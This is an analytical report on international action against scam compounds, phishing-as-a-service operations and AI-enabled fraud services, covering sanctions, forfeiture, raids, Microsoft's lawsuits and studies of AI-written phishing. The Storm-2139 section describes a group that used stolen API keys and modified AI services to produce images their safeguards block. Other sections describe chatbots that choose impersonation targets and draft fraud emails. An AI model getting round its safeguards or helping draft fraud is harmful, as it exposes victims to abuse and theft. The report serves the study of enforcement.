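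A study that the complaint cites estimates the revenue of Cambodia's scam industry at $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year. Nobody can audit such a figure, but if it is even roughly right, the owners can easily pay police officers more than their salaries, even if the police receive foreign aid.

### Sanctions and public naming

On 14 October 2025 the United States unsealed an indictment against Chen, went to court to claim about $15 billion in bitcoin, and sanctioned 146 people and companies connected with the Prince Group. Britain sanctioned Chen, his holding company and his main associates the same day.

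The US Treasury can put a person on its sanctions list without a trial. Americans must then freeze and report any of that person's property they hold, and stop doing business with the person. The freeze also covers any company in which listed people together own at least half. Foreign banks have reason to drop listed customers because a bank that routes their payments through the United States risks American penalties. The brand owners who complained to Visa had to buy something from each pill seller to find its bank, whereas the Treasury can warn every bank at once by publishing a name.

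A separate rule forbids American banks to keep accounts for the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, and requires them to take reasonable steps to keep Huione's payments out of the accounts they run for other foreign banks. The Treasury calculated that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, but its announcement links only about $373 million of this to particular crimes: $37 million to North Korean thefts, $36 million to cryptocurrency investment scams and $300 million to other online scams.

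The U.S. Department of the Treasury reported the results in a second announcement, *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* (2026). By then, other countries had made arrests and had seized property and frozen assets worth billions of dollars in total. Publicity helped investigators and reporters know where to look. The indictment gave little information about where Chen's alleged co-conspirators lived, but The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) reported that several had held large assets in Singapore.

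Huione had tried to get round the ban, so in the same announcement the Treasury proposed extending it to another company, H-Pay Service, and to any successor. It also listed 35 more people and companies, including Chen's alleged second-in-command, Hu Xiaowei, whom it had already listed under an alias in October 2025. A bank that searched its records only for that alias could have missed accounts in his other names.

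CSIS's *Taking on Cyber Scams* suggests that asset freezes may have little direct effect on foreign gangs and are useful mainly as a signal to banks and governments that complicity has consequences. That is probably right about a small crew that rents its servers and keeps its savings in a private cryptocurrency wallet, but it seems too pessimistic about a conglomerate with hotels, a bank and companies in more than thirty countries. CSIS also warns that criminals hide behind companies that look legitimate, which makes it easy to sanction an honest business by mistake. The business can ask the Treasury to remove it from the sanctions list, but its money stays frozen in the meantime.

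Publicly naming a suspect can also prevent an arrest. Chen was in the United States two and a half years before the indictment, and if prosecutors had charged him in secret, the FBI might have caught him on a later visit. A suspect who knows he has been charged is likely to stay in his own country. Naming therefore makes most sense for someone with visible property and respectable partners to lose, while a sealed indictment is more useful for a phishing developer who owns little and takes holidays abroad.

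### The case against the bitcoin

The bitcoin case is a civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself. The owner does not have to be convicted, and the government only has to show that the property is more likely than not connected with a crime. According to an article for defrauded investors on the legal website Mondaq, the government can use this procedure to take fugitives' property, and it brings everyone who claims a share into one court.

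The government still has to get hold of the property. The 127,271 bitcoin had been at 25 addresses in private wallets whose keys Chen held, so no exchange could have frozen them. By the time prosecutors filed the case, the coins were at addresses the government controlled. Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* reports that prosecutors have not explained how the coins got there. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* summarises a March 2026 motion in which Chen's lawyers challenged this lack of explanation and accused the government of misidentifying images. Unless the government explains its method, other countries cannot tell whether they could repeat it.

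Fraud victims will also have to compete for the money with victims of terrorism who hold claims against Iran and argue that some of the coins came from there. According to the complaint, one of the mining businesses through which Chen laundered money had facilities in Iran. In March 2026 the judge allowed hundreds of people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue their claim, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin (BTC)* (2025). The court has since accepted late claims, and in July it was still setting the first deadlines for exchanging evidence. If fraud victims receive even a tenth of the coins at their October 2025 value, they will get $1.5 billion, about 800 times what the FTC brought back from Canada in the E.M.A. case.

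### Why Cambodia gave up Chen

In January 2026 Cambodia took away Chen's titles and citizenship and sent him to China rather than to the United States, where prosecutors had charged him with offences that carry up to 40 years in prison. China has since added a charge of intentional injury, which could lead to the death penalty (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*). In June Cambodia also extradited Liu Ren, one of Chen's chief associates. Chinese police accuse Liu of founding a group that ran gambling sites and aggressively recruited Chinese customers (Zhang, 2026, *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*).

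If the American allegations are true, Chen had protection for about ten years and lost it within three months of the sanctions. The timing suggests the sanctions mattered. A businessman whose bank and hotels cannot deal in dollars is less useful to his political friends and may embarrass them.

But Cambodia had other reasons to act. Its prime minister, Hun Manet, had called the scam networks a threat to the legitimate economy and begun a national crackdown in July 2025, before the sanctions. According to *Cambodia's Scam Center Cleanup* (Quitzon, 2026), fighting on the Thai border that year had also drawn foreign attention to the compounds. China also had an interest, since its citizens were among those robbed and trafficked. In 2023 a 25-year-old Chinese man was murdered at a site connected with the Prince Group's casino business. Nobody outside the governments concerned can separate the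 effect of American sanctions from that of Chinese pressure.

Diplomats can use such motives. A government that ignores complaints about foreign victims may listen when the same gang is robbing its own citizens, driving away tourists or causing its honest banks to lose access to dollars. Handing a suspect to a friendly state may also be easier for it than handing him to the state that complained first. The United States did not get to try Chen, but he is in custody in China and can hardly run compounds from there.

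A trial in China has disadvantages for other countries and for American victims. Chinese prosecutors may be reluctant to investigate the claim that Chen bribed Chinese officers, although evidence of bribery could help other countries identify whoever protected him. American victims have no obvious part in a case about intentional injury, and their best chance of compensation remains the bitcoin in New York.

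### Whether the compounds closed

In August 2026 Cambodia announced that it had eradicated large-scale online scams. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reports Cambodia's figures for July 2025 to 20 August 2026. The authorities investigated 793 suspected locations and raided 624. They detained nearly 30,000 suspects, of whom 3,477 were in prison awaiting trial, and deported 58,266 foreigners whom they described as rescued. Parliament had passed a law in March that allows life sentences for running scam operations.

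Amnesty International had reached a very different conclusion in June. It identified 86 compounds operating as of April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, and found signs of government action at only 24 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Officials claimed by then to have acted against more than 250 centres. Amnesty called many of the interventions "reactive, ineffective", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

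The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. The government counts suspected locations, which can include a rented floor or a house, while Amnesty counts compounds. Police could raid hundreds of small sites and leave the best-known compounds alone, which is close to what Amnesty alleges. Amnesty's count also ends in April, four months before the government's, so some of the 62 compounds it found untouched may have closed in the meantime. The rise from 53 to 86 may partly reflect better detection.

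The most encouraging independent evidence comes from Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese charity that helps trafficked people. Its founder told the Associated Press that calls for help from Cambodia had fallen drastically but not stopped. The charity has no reason to exaggerate the Cambodian government's success, but calls would also fall if the gangs had moved their captives to another country, recruited fewer Vietnamese or confiscated more phones.

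There is also good evidence of displacement. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, saw compounds splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. Julia Dickson of CSIS described a move from large compounds on the border to smaller ones in cities. She thought many raids were for show, because somebody had probably warned the important people first. Smaller sites are harder to find, but they probably cost more to run per worker, since every building needs its own guards and internet connection. The raids may therefore have raised the gangs' costs without closing them down.

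A count of buildings does not measure how much fraud the raids prevented. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in July 2026 that scams of this kind cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. The Cambodian crackdown began only in the middle of that year, so the estimate is of little use for judging its effect. A better test would be to track payments to cryptocurrency addresses that investigators had linked to particular compounds before the raids, and check whether the payments stopped or moved.

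### What raids do to the people inside

Human rights groups object that raids punish the workers and spare the owners. Amnesty found that the authorities treated many people who escaped or left the compounds as immigration offenders. Survivors depended on charities, local residents and foreign embassies for food, shelter and a way home. According to Dickson, some who had nowhere to go ended up in another compound, often against their will. The Cambodian figure for foreigners "rescued and deported" does not show how many received any help as trafficking victims.

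The objection's point about owners is also well founded, despite Chen's extradition. By October 2026 Cambodia had arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the compounds, according to The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026). The men it extradited were born in China or wanted there. Arresting local politicians and landowners would be a harder test of the government's intentions, because they are its allies.

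Raids are still worth carrying out, because without them the captives stay behind barbed wire and the fraud continues. But a raid should come with somewhere for people to sleep, interviewers who can tell a captive from a manager, and embassies ready to replace confiscated passports. If police first freeze the owner's property and arrest the people who run the site, the owner has less money to recapture the workers.

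Foreign governments can pay for some of this, but they have been slow to. A US bill, the Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act, would let the State Department support people trafficked into scam centres and let the president sanction officials who benefit. CSIS points out that a House committee removed the bill's dedicated funding in December 2025, so the programme would have to compete for money with other work against drugs, money laundering and international crime.

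### Phishing services run from China

Phishing developers need no dormitories or guards, so the victims' countries have even fewer physical targets. In November 2025 Google sued 25 unidentified defendants in New York over Lighthouse, a phishing kit it believed people in China were running. Customers used Lighthouse to send text messages about unpaid road tolls and undelivered parcels, with links to copies of official websites. Google counted more than a million victims in over 120 countries. As in the BadBox case, it relied on racketeering, trademark and computer intrusion law.

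A day after announcing the suit, Google said that Lighthouse had shut down. The operators had told customers on Telegram that they had lost a cloud server because of complaints. No Chinese official had to answer a request. But nobody went to prison, and the developers kept their skills and presumably their code.

In October 2026 Microsoft acted against three related services, which it said Chinese cybercriminals were using. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*, describes what each one sold:

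| Service | What it sold |
|---|---|
| CoGUI | Ready-made websites and messages imitating companies, banks and government agencies, which criminals used heavily against people in Japan |
| Iron Man | A subscription to more than 2,300 fake pages, including postal services, traffic fines, tax offices and banks, tailored to dozens of countries |
| YAM Store | Stolen or fraudulently opened Microsoft and Google accounts, and domains tied to real or expired organisations |

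Together, the services had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January. The investigation began in 2025, when Japan's National Police Agency alerted Microsoft to campaigns against people in Japan. These led investigators from CoGUI to the other two services. The security company Resecurity helped infiltrate the services. Health-ISAC, an association through which healthcare organisations share security information, joined Microsoft in seeking an American court order.

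The order let Microsoft seize and redirect domains in the services' infrastructure. Microsoft also disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected with YAM Store and began blocking over 100,000 domains used for impersonation. The accounts may be the most damaging loss, because YAM Store priced them partly by age, and an account with several years of history has to be stolen or built up over that time.

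Criminals had begun moving from CoGUI to Iron Man by the middle of 2026, months before the court order, so changing suppliers was evidently easy. Microsoft thought the three services shared developers or at least worked closely together. Acting against all three at once removed the easiest alternatives, but it could not shut down rival services. When Microsoft announced the operation, eleven months after Lighthouse went offline, its lawyer Steven Masada still described the toll messages as something people received every day.

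Greig reports no arrests in China. A month earlier, British police had arrested two people after Microsoft took EvilTokens, another phishing service, offline. Chinese police have less reason to act over CoGUI than they had over the Prince Group, because CoGUI's victims were mostly in Japan, while Liu Ren's alleged gambling customers were Chinese. Prince Group executives had discussed how little American and Chinese police worked together. They used a Chinese cryptocurrency exchange that, according to the US complaint, does not respond to American legal demands.

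Japan, the United States and the companies can therefore keep raising the developers' costs, but they will probably have to do it repeatedly. They can also collect evidence in case a developer travels abroad or robs somebody in China. The YAM Store investigation may help with this, because a marketplace has to keep some record of its sellers and customers.

### The American executive order of March 2026

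President Trump signed an executive order on cybercrime and fraud against Americans on 6 March 2026. According to The Cipher Brief's *New Presidential Executive Order Targets Transnational Cybercrime*, a supportive opinion article, the order treats online fraud as an attack by foreign criminal organisations as well as a consumer problem. It required the Justice Department and four other departments to prepare an action plan by July and put the president's homeland security adviser in charge of coordinating it.

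Trump's order changed priorities more than legal powers. The Treasury presented its listing of another 35 Prince Group targets later that year as part of the new policy, but it froze their property under a 2011 order on transnational criminal organisations. The United States had already used the 2011 order against the Prince Group five months before Trump signed the new one. Closer coordination could still be valuable, and the FBI also seized infrastructure that Huione had used on the day of the second round of sanctions.

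The article's main complaint is that the White House and Congress had set aside nothing comparable to the £250 million Britain had committed to fighting fraud over three years. Britain's commitment included £31 million for a centre where police, intelligence agencies, banks and telephone companies would analyse fraud data together. The US administration, meanwhile, had proposed cutting the FBI's budget by $555 million. Britain's reporting system used AI to sort victims' complaints, while the FBI told Congress in late March that it was still analysing complaints by hand.

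## Actions so far against AI-enabled fraud and abuse services

Between December 2024 and September 2026, Microsoft sued four criminal services that it connected with AI. They relied on AI to very different degrees. Storm-2139 sold only AI services, while RedVDS rented ordinary computers to criminals, some of whom used AI tools on them. Microsoft supplied most of the published facts about the cases, including the estimates of harm, and it has an interest in showing that its lawsuits work.

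### Storm-2139

The group Storm-2139 sold access to AI models that other people were paying for. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and gives each customer a key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account in each request. Some customers had left their keys exposed on public websites, where the group collected them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users. The users mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented.

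The group's product was entirely AI-based, and its software also altered the AI services to produce images their safeguards normally block. This was image abuse, not fraud, but a fraud ring could similarly use stolen keys to write its messages at someone else's expense.

Microsoft traced members of the group to Iran, Britain, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the United States. Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* reports that the company revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards when it discovered the thefts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten John Does in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group needed. The seizure was a way to investigate the group as well as disrupt it, because Masada expected the site to provide evidence about who ran the operation and how it made money.

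After the court papers became public in January 2025, members began guessing which of them were the John Does. One posted a link to the supposed LinkedIn profile of "Fiz", a leading member. Others published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else, and one claimed in an email that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users.

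In February Microsoft named four of the John Does: Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") in Iran, Alan Krysiak ("Drago") in Britain, Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") in Vietnam. Microsoft says its first court filing helped it learn more about the group, but does not explain which evidence identified which person. Accusations from people trying to save themselves need checking. The method also worked because the members barely trusted one another and gossiped where investigators could read it, whereas a small group of old friends would probably have kept quiet.

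Microsoft was then preparing to refer the members to police in several countries. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Microsoft's later list of cases, where the group appears as FizzDogg, includes arrests or sentences for some other services but none for this one. A government that refuses to act can't explain the lack of arrests, at least for the members in Britain and the United States.

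### RaccoonO365

RaccoonO365 rented out kits for stealing Microsoft logins. The kits supplied emails, attachments and websites with Microsoft's branding, and could bypass a second login code. Microsoft linked the kits to at least 5,000 stolen logins in 94 countries from July 2024 onwards. Customers used them in a tax-themed campaign against more than 2,300 American organisations and attacked at least 20 healthcare organisations.

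The operators began advertising an extra AI service, AI-MailCheck, only shortly before the takedown. Microsoft believed it would make attacks larger and more effective, but published no figures on how many customers used it. Customers had already been using the kits to steal logins for about a year without it.

The operators sold the kits on Telegram, where they had more than 850 members. Microsoft found at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency payments, which it estimated came from 100 to 200 subscriptions. Each subscriber could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day, so 200 customers could in theory have sent about 660 million emails a year. Microsoft's figure of "hundreds of millions" of potential emails comes from this calculation, which assumes that every customer used the full allowance every day. That is unlikely.

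In September 2025 Microsoft and Health-ISAC obtained a federal court order in New York and seized 338 websites. The security company Cloudflare helped take down the infrastructure. The operators had accidentally revealed a secret cryptocurrency wallet, which helped Microsoft identify the alleged leader as Joshua Ogundipe, a programmer in Nigeria. Microsoft believed he had written most of the code and referred him to police abroad.

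The FBI passed Microsoft's information to the Nigerian police, according to Tell's *Microsoft 365 Cyberattack Foiled*. Between 20 September and 4 October, the police arrested three men, whom they named as Joshua, James and Okitipi Samuel, according to Legit.ng's *FBI Team Up with Nigerian Police, Arrest Lagos-Based Int'l Suspect*. The arrests came within weeks of the seizure, although the police did not announce them until December. Because the Americans passed on a tip instead of making a formal request, the Nigerian police could trace payments and search homes under their own law.

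The police called Samuel the main suspect and the developer of the phishing service. The Record's *Nigeria arrests suspected RaccoonO365 phishing kit developer on tip from Microsoft, FBI* adds that the other two were not tied to the operation. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's allegation that Ogundipe led it. If the Joshua they arrested was Ogundipe, the police had not connected him with the crime. If not, Ogundipe may still have been free. Microsoft could be right about Ogundipe in either case, but it had published his name, photograph and employment profile before any court had tested the allegation.

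### RedVDS

RedVDS rented out virtual machines running pirated copies of Windows. It promised to keep no record of customers' activity, and customers could wipe a machine and get a new IP address within minutes. German police put the number of users at more than 13,000, according to VOI's *Microsoft and European Police Successfully Shut Down RedVDS, the World's Cybercrime Center*.

RedVDS offered no AI, so customers used outside tools. Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) found that some had used ChatGPT to write phishing messages in better English. Others had visited Microsoft's Copilot, the writing assistants Grammarly and QuillBot, and a video editor. In "hundreds of cases", Microsoft saw attackers use face-swapping, video manipulation or voice cloning to impersonate people. Even if each case involved a different customer, those customers would be less than 8 per cent of 13,000 users, although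 Microsoft could not have seen every case.

The largest theft that Microsoft describes was carried out by email and required no cloned voice. In April 2025 a vice-president at H2-Pharma, an Alabama drug company, asked a German supplier whether it could accept a different kind of bank transfer, and the supplier said no. Thieves who had been reading the mailbox then wrote from an address with one extra letter, said the transfer would be possible after all, and supplied an American account number. The vice-president sent 44 cents as a test. The thieves confirmed it had arrived, and H2-Pharma sent them more than $7.3 million in two payments. The company discovered the fraud on 20 May, when the real supplier asked for its money.

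The company behind RedVDS claimed to be in the Bahamas, at the address of a university building demolished in 2024. German investigators presumed the suspects were in a Middle Eastern country they did not name, according to heise's *Raid in Germany*.

Microsoft found RedVDS because its operators had carelessly copied one Windows machine for every customer without changing the computer name. Normal hosting companies give each machine a different name, so Microsoft could distinguish RedVDS machines from those of ordinary customers across at least five hosting companies in five countries. Its investigators also posed as customers and followed the cryptocurrency payments.

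In January 2026 Microsoft and the authorities acted in three countries, and each action had a different purpose:

- In the United States, Microsoft obtained an order to seize the two domains that hosted the marketplace and the customer portal.
- In Britain, it sued to get information about the operators and customers. This was its first civil cybercrime claim there, according to Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, in *Fraud as a service*.
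- In Germany, prosecutors and police seized servers at a data centre in Limburg, disrupting the central marketplace.

H2-Pharma and a Florida condominium association that had lost nearly $500,000 joined Microsoft as plaintiffs in the American suit. They benefited from an investigation they could not have paid for, and Microsoft could show the judge how much individual victims had lost.

Machines that customers had already rented kept running after the marketplace was seized, so Microsoft used its Statutory Automated Disruption program to notify the hosting companies and ask them to act. Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* describes these notices as semi-automated and based on local law, with employees checking that they reach the right people. Within a week, 95 per cent of the RedVDS machines were offline. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global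 coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*, about the Tycoon takedown that March, still put the share of RedVDS machines offline at more than 95 per cent.

RedVDS apparently did not recover within two months, which is a better result than many domain seizures have achieved. But its machines shared a computer name, which made them unusually easy to find. If the operators returned under a new brand and gave each machine its own name, Microsoft's count would miss those machines until the company found another way to identify them. Customers could also rent from other providers. German police had arrested nobody when they announced the seizure.

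### How much RedVDS customers stole

Microsoft has published three totals for the losses:

| Total | Period and place | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About $40 million | United States, since March 2025 | The announcement of January 2026 |
| More than $66 million | Worldwide, since 2019, confirmed cases only | A later feature article about the takedown |
| About $70 million | United States, since March 2025 | The list of Microsoft's cases, which runs to June 2026 |

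The first and last totals cover the same country and start on the same date. The increase could come from victims who reported their losses after January, or from old reports that investigators later linked to RedVDS. heise gives the period for the $40 million as seven months, although March to January is about ten.

The $66 million is harder to explain. A worldwide total since 2019 should be at least as large as an American total since 2025, because it includes the same losses. The article may have used an older count than the list, or Microsoft may have required stronger proof for "confirmed" losses than for "reported" ones. Microsoft has explained neither figure, so it is safest to treat $40 million as the American losses known in January 2026 and the higher totals as later estimates that are not fully consistent.

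Cawley's September headline about a $66 million marketplace for virtual machines probably also refers to RedVDS, since the product and the sum match. If so, the $66 million is the amount victims lost, not the size of the marketplace, and the headline refers to the January takedown.

None of the totals measures what AI contributed or what the takedown saved. H2-Pharma and the condominium association together account for almost a fifth of the $40 million. Microsoft says both fell victim to emails from lookalike addresses, which the thieves could have sent from another company's server.

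### EvilTokens

EvilTokens combined a phishing kit with a chatbot that read victims' email, and its makers had used AI to write much of its code. It started in February 2026 and cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). A customer would pay about $7,500 in the first year, compared with less than $300 for the cheapest RedVDS machine. Most victims received an email about something like an invoice or a shared file, which led them to enter a device code that let the thief into their account. Changing the password afterwards did not necessarily shut the thief out.

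The chatbot did work that had previously taken criminals days or weeks. It could go through as many as 5,000 emails at a time, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft takes down EvilTokens service that used AI to turn stolen inboxes* (2026). It picked out the employees who could approve large payments, their managers, and the suppliers they dealt with. Customers could use ready-made prompts to ask for the organisation's "money movers" or for the best person to impersonate. The chatbot then suggested a fraud and drafted the message. The security company Huntress found that an attacker could go from a stolen login to a finished email requesting a bank transfer within minutes, a researcher said in May on CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2026).

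The alleged operators were in Britain. Microsoft reported the service to London's Metropolitan Police in August 2026 and, with Health-ISAC, sued in an American court. On 18 September officers searched two addresses and arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. The partners included Cloudflare, OpenAI and two companies that could help trace the money, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the analysis firm TRM Labs. Coinbase and Microsoft announced the takedown jointly (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*).

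Police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. Unlike Ogundipe, neither man was named by Microsoft or the police. Microsoft thought other people might have helped run the service. By then, Microsoft had linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 stolen mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations, most of them American. It has not published a total for the money stolen. Thieves who had already copied a mailbox could still use its contents and give the messages to another AI model.

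### Closing accounts at AI companies

Microsoft could seize the domains of all these services without knowing anything about AI. Companies that host AI models can also act against abuse themselves, because every request passes through their computers. They use automated filters to flag suspicious requests, and their investigators look for other accounts with the same payment details, internet addresses or wording. If the accounts are connected, the company can close them all at once and warn other companies or the police.

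A company doesn't need a court order to drop customers who break the rules, because its terms of service allow it. It can do this wherever the customer lives, including in countries that never answer requests for evidence. But the company acts as both investigator and judge, and an honest customer banned by mistake may have no one else to appeal to.

Fraud is often hard to recognise from a single request. A thief who asks ChatGPT to correct the English in a payment reminder makes the same request as thousands of honest bookkeepers, and many of the people on RedVDS machines seem to have used AI this way. EvilTokens was probably easier to spot because, although an auditor might also ask a program to find bank transfers in a mailbox, few honest users would ask whom to impersonate, and hardly any would ask about hundreds of unrelated companies.

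Storm-2139's requests came through the accounts of real customers whose keys the group had stolen, so closing those accounts would have punished the victims. Microsoft had to cancel the group's access instead, but the group could still look for more exposed keys.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe some of their bans in threat reports. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts used to translate and write messages for romance and investment scams. It shared its findings with Meta, which traced the activity to what seemed to be a newly opened compound in Cambodia. That June OpenAI described another group, probably also in Cambodia, that had written job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. The offers promised implausibly high pay for liking social media posts, and people who accepted were later asked for money.

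Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Telegram bot for romance fraudsters with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Anthropic's Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. In November 2025, Google reported that a North Korean group known for stealing cryptocurrency had used its Gemini model to research digital wallets and write messages, including excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. Google disabled the group's access.

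The North Korean group kept operating after it lost access to Gemini. In February 2026 Google's security subsidiary Mandiant described another attack by the group, in which the victim reported seeing an apparent deepfake of a chief executive on a video call. Less is publicly known about what the scam groups did next. An AI company may recognise a banned group that returns to its service, but it cannot see one that moves to a competitor or downloads an open-weight model. A lack of returning accounts is therefore poor evidence that the fraud has stopped.

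Some services don't have to move when an AI company cuts them off, because they can send their requests to another company they already use. EvilTokens drew on several AI models, and Microsoft declined to name the suppliers other than OpenAI. The pill seller 33Drugs used several banks in the same way, but a spare AI account costs far less than a spare bank account and takes minutes to open. A ban by one company is therefore more like losing a domain than losing a bank, unless the other companies learn of it and act at about the same time.

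The account records may be more useful than the ban if they help identify the fraudster. A company could collect more evidence by watching a group before banning it, but it would be letting people lose money in the meantime. Preserving the records before closing the accounts would avoid most of this conflict.

### Comparing the results

One way to judge how much AI mattered in each case is to ask what would have been left if the AI had stopped working:

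| Service | What would have been left without AI | Time in operation before the takedown | Arrests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Nothing to sell | Unknown | None |
| RaccoonO365 | The phishing kits | About 14 months | Three, but police tied only one man to the service |
| RedVDS | The whole rental business | At least six years | None |
| EvilTokens | The phishing kit, but customers would have had to read the stolen mail themselves | Seven months | Two, both released on bail |

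Microsoft's "AI abuse" label is a poor guide to whether AI crime is growing. Microsoft applies it to RaccoonO365 because of a late addition to its kits, but not to Tycoon 2FA, whose operators used AI to make decoy pages. A count of labelled cases would therefore partly reflect how Microsoft classifies its lawsuits.

Arrests have tracked suspects' location more closely than their use of AI. Police in Nigeria and Britain were willing to act on information from abroad and made arrests, while the presumed operators of RedVDS stayed out of reach despite court action in two countries and a raid in a third. Storm-2139 is the exception, because some of its members lived in countries that could have arrested them but did not. Police may have given image abuse a lower priority, or may still have been building their cases.

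There is much less evidence on how much crime the takedowns prevented. Microsoft reports the domains it seized and, for RedVDS, the machines that went offline, but nobody has published an independent count of attacks before and after any of the four actions. As with the attack-for-hire sites, the sellers may have lost customers without any lasting fall in attacks, because the services shared customers with each other and with their rivals. People who used RaccoonO365 before its takedown also rented from RedVDS, and criminals used RedVDS machines to send Tycoon's phishing emails. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) argues that the loss of one such service can weaken the others, but Tycoon was still large enough to need its own takedown two months after RedVDS went offline.

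Microsoft could help settle the question for EvilTokens. It runs the login system that the thieves abused, so it can see how many accounts they entered with device codes each week, whichever kit they used. If that total fell in late September 2026 and stayed down, the takedown probably prevented crime. If only the logins connected with EvilTokens fell, its customers found another supplier.

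## Which measures fit which kinds of AI-enabled fraud

The AI services that Microsoft sued each had a website or server that a court could reach, but many fraud rings that use AI have no such website or server. A ring may hold ordinary accounts with a company such as OpenAI, buy access from a criminal reseller, or run an open-weight model on its own or a rented computer. A scam compound may give its workers a chatbot to help them write. What the authorities can seize and who holds the evidence differ in each case.

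### How fraud rings use AI

The best evidence from inside the compounds comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 people who worked there, mostly low-level workers whom the gangs had trafficked. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a more polished version of their own draft. Thirty of the 34 connected through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers had forbidden Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so the evidence of these chats went to an American company.

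In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by text. A language model could do much of this work, but nobody interviewed described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were cheaper than paying an AI company for each message, though this may have changed, because the interviews ended in 2025 and the price of AI has been falling.

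INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) planning and executing whole frauds. Microsoft saw criminals experimenting with agents, but not on a large scale, and people still chose the targets. The accounts are compatible because INTERPOL describes the software's capabilities, while Microsoft describes how most criminals were using it. Microsoft thought unreliable software was one of the main obstacles to wider use, and better models may remove that obstacle.

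INTERPOL also estimates that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud. The figure comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and it measures revenue, not profit. Chainalysis found that scam operations with visible cryptocurrency links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million on average, while those without took $719,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. If both kinds of operation lasted equally long, the AI-linked ones made nine times as many transfers for 4.5 times as much money, so each transfer was worth about half as much. This suggests that the gangs used AI to reach more people, not to take more from each one. But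 large gangs may also be more likely to buy AI tools, and they would have earned more anyway.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime found that losses from online scams at least tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026). AI can't explain all of the increase, because the gangs were also recruiting people. By late 2025 INTERPOL had found trafficked workers of nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 early that year, and had reports of new scam centres in West Africa, Central America and the Middle East. When an investment pitch fails, scammers in some compounds now blackmail the victim with sexual images, which may be AI-generated.

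### What controlled studies found

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address, and open-weight models on their own computers turned the results into a short profile and a personal email. Of the 3,310 people assigned one of these emails, 10.0 per cent clicked on the link. The click rate was 3.7 per cent for a generic email written by AI and 4.1 per cent for a generic one written by a person. A phishing expert also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, and 24 people clicked.

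The researchers' conclusion that personalisation almost tripled the click rate probably overstates its effect, because most people who received a generic email had no public information online and may have behaved differently for other reasons. Some generic emails did go to people with public information, and between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent of these people clicked on the AI version, depending on how much about them was online. Compared with them, personalisation raised the click rate by only about half, although the comparison groups had around a hundred people each.

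Staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered all the rates. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, which a real gang would have to evade.

The AI emails cost about $150 in total, or 45 cents a click. The expert spent seven minutes on each email, or roughly half an hour per click. At that speed, 50 people could have written to all 3,310 employees in a working day. If they wrote as well as the expert, they would have got more than twice as many clicks as the AI did. AI therefore saves a small gang a lot of work, but much less for a compound with hundreds of captive workers.

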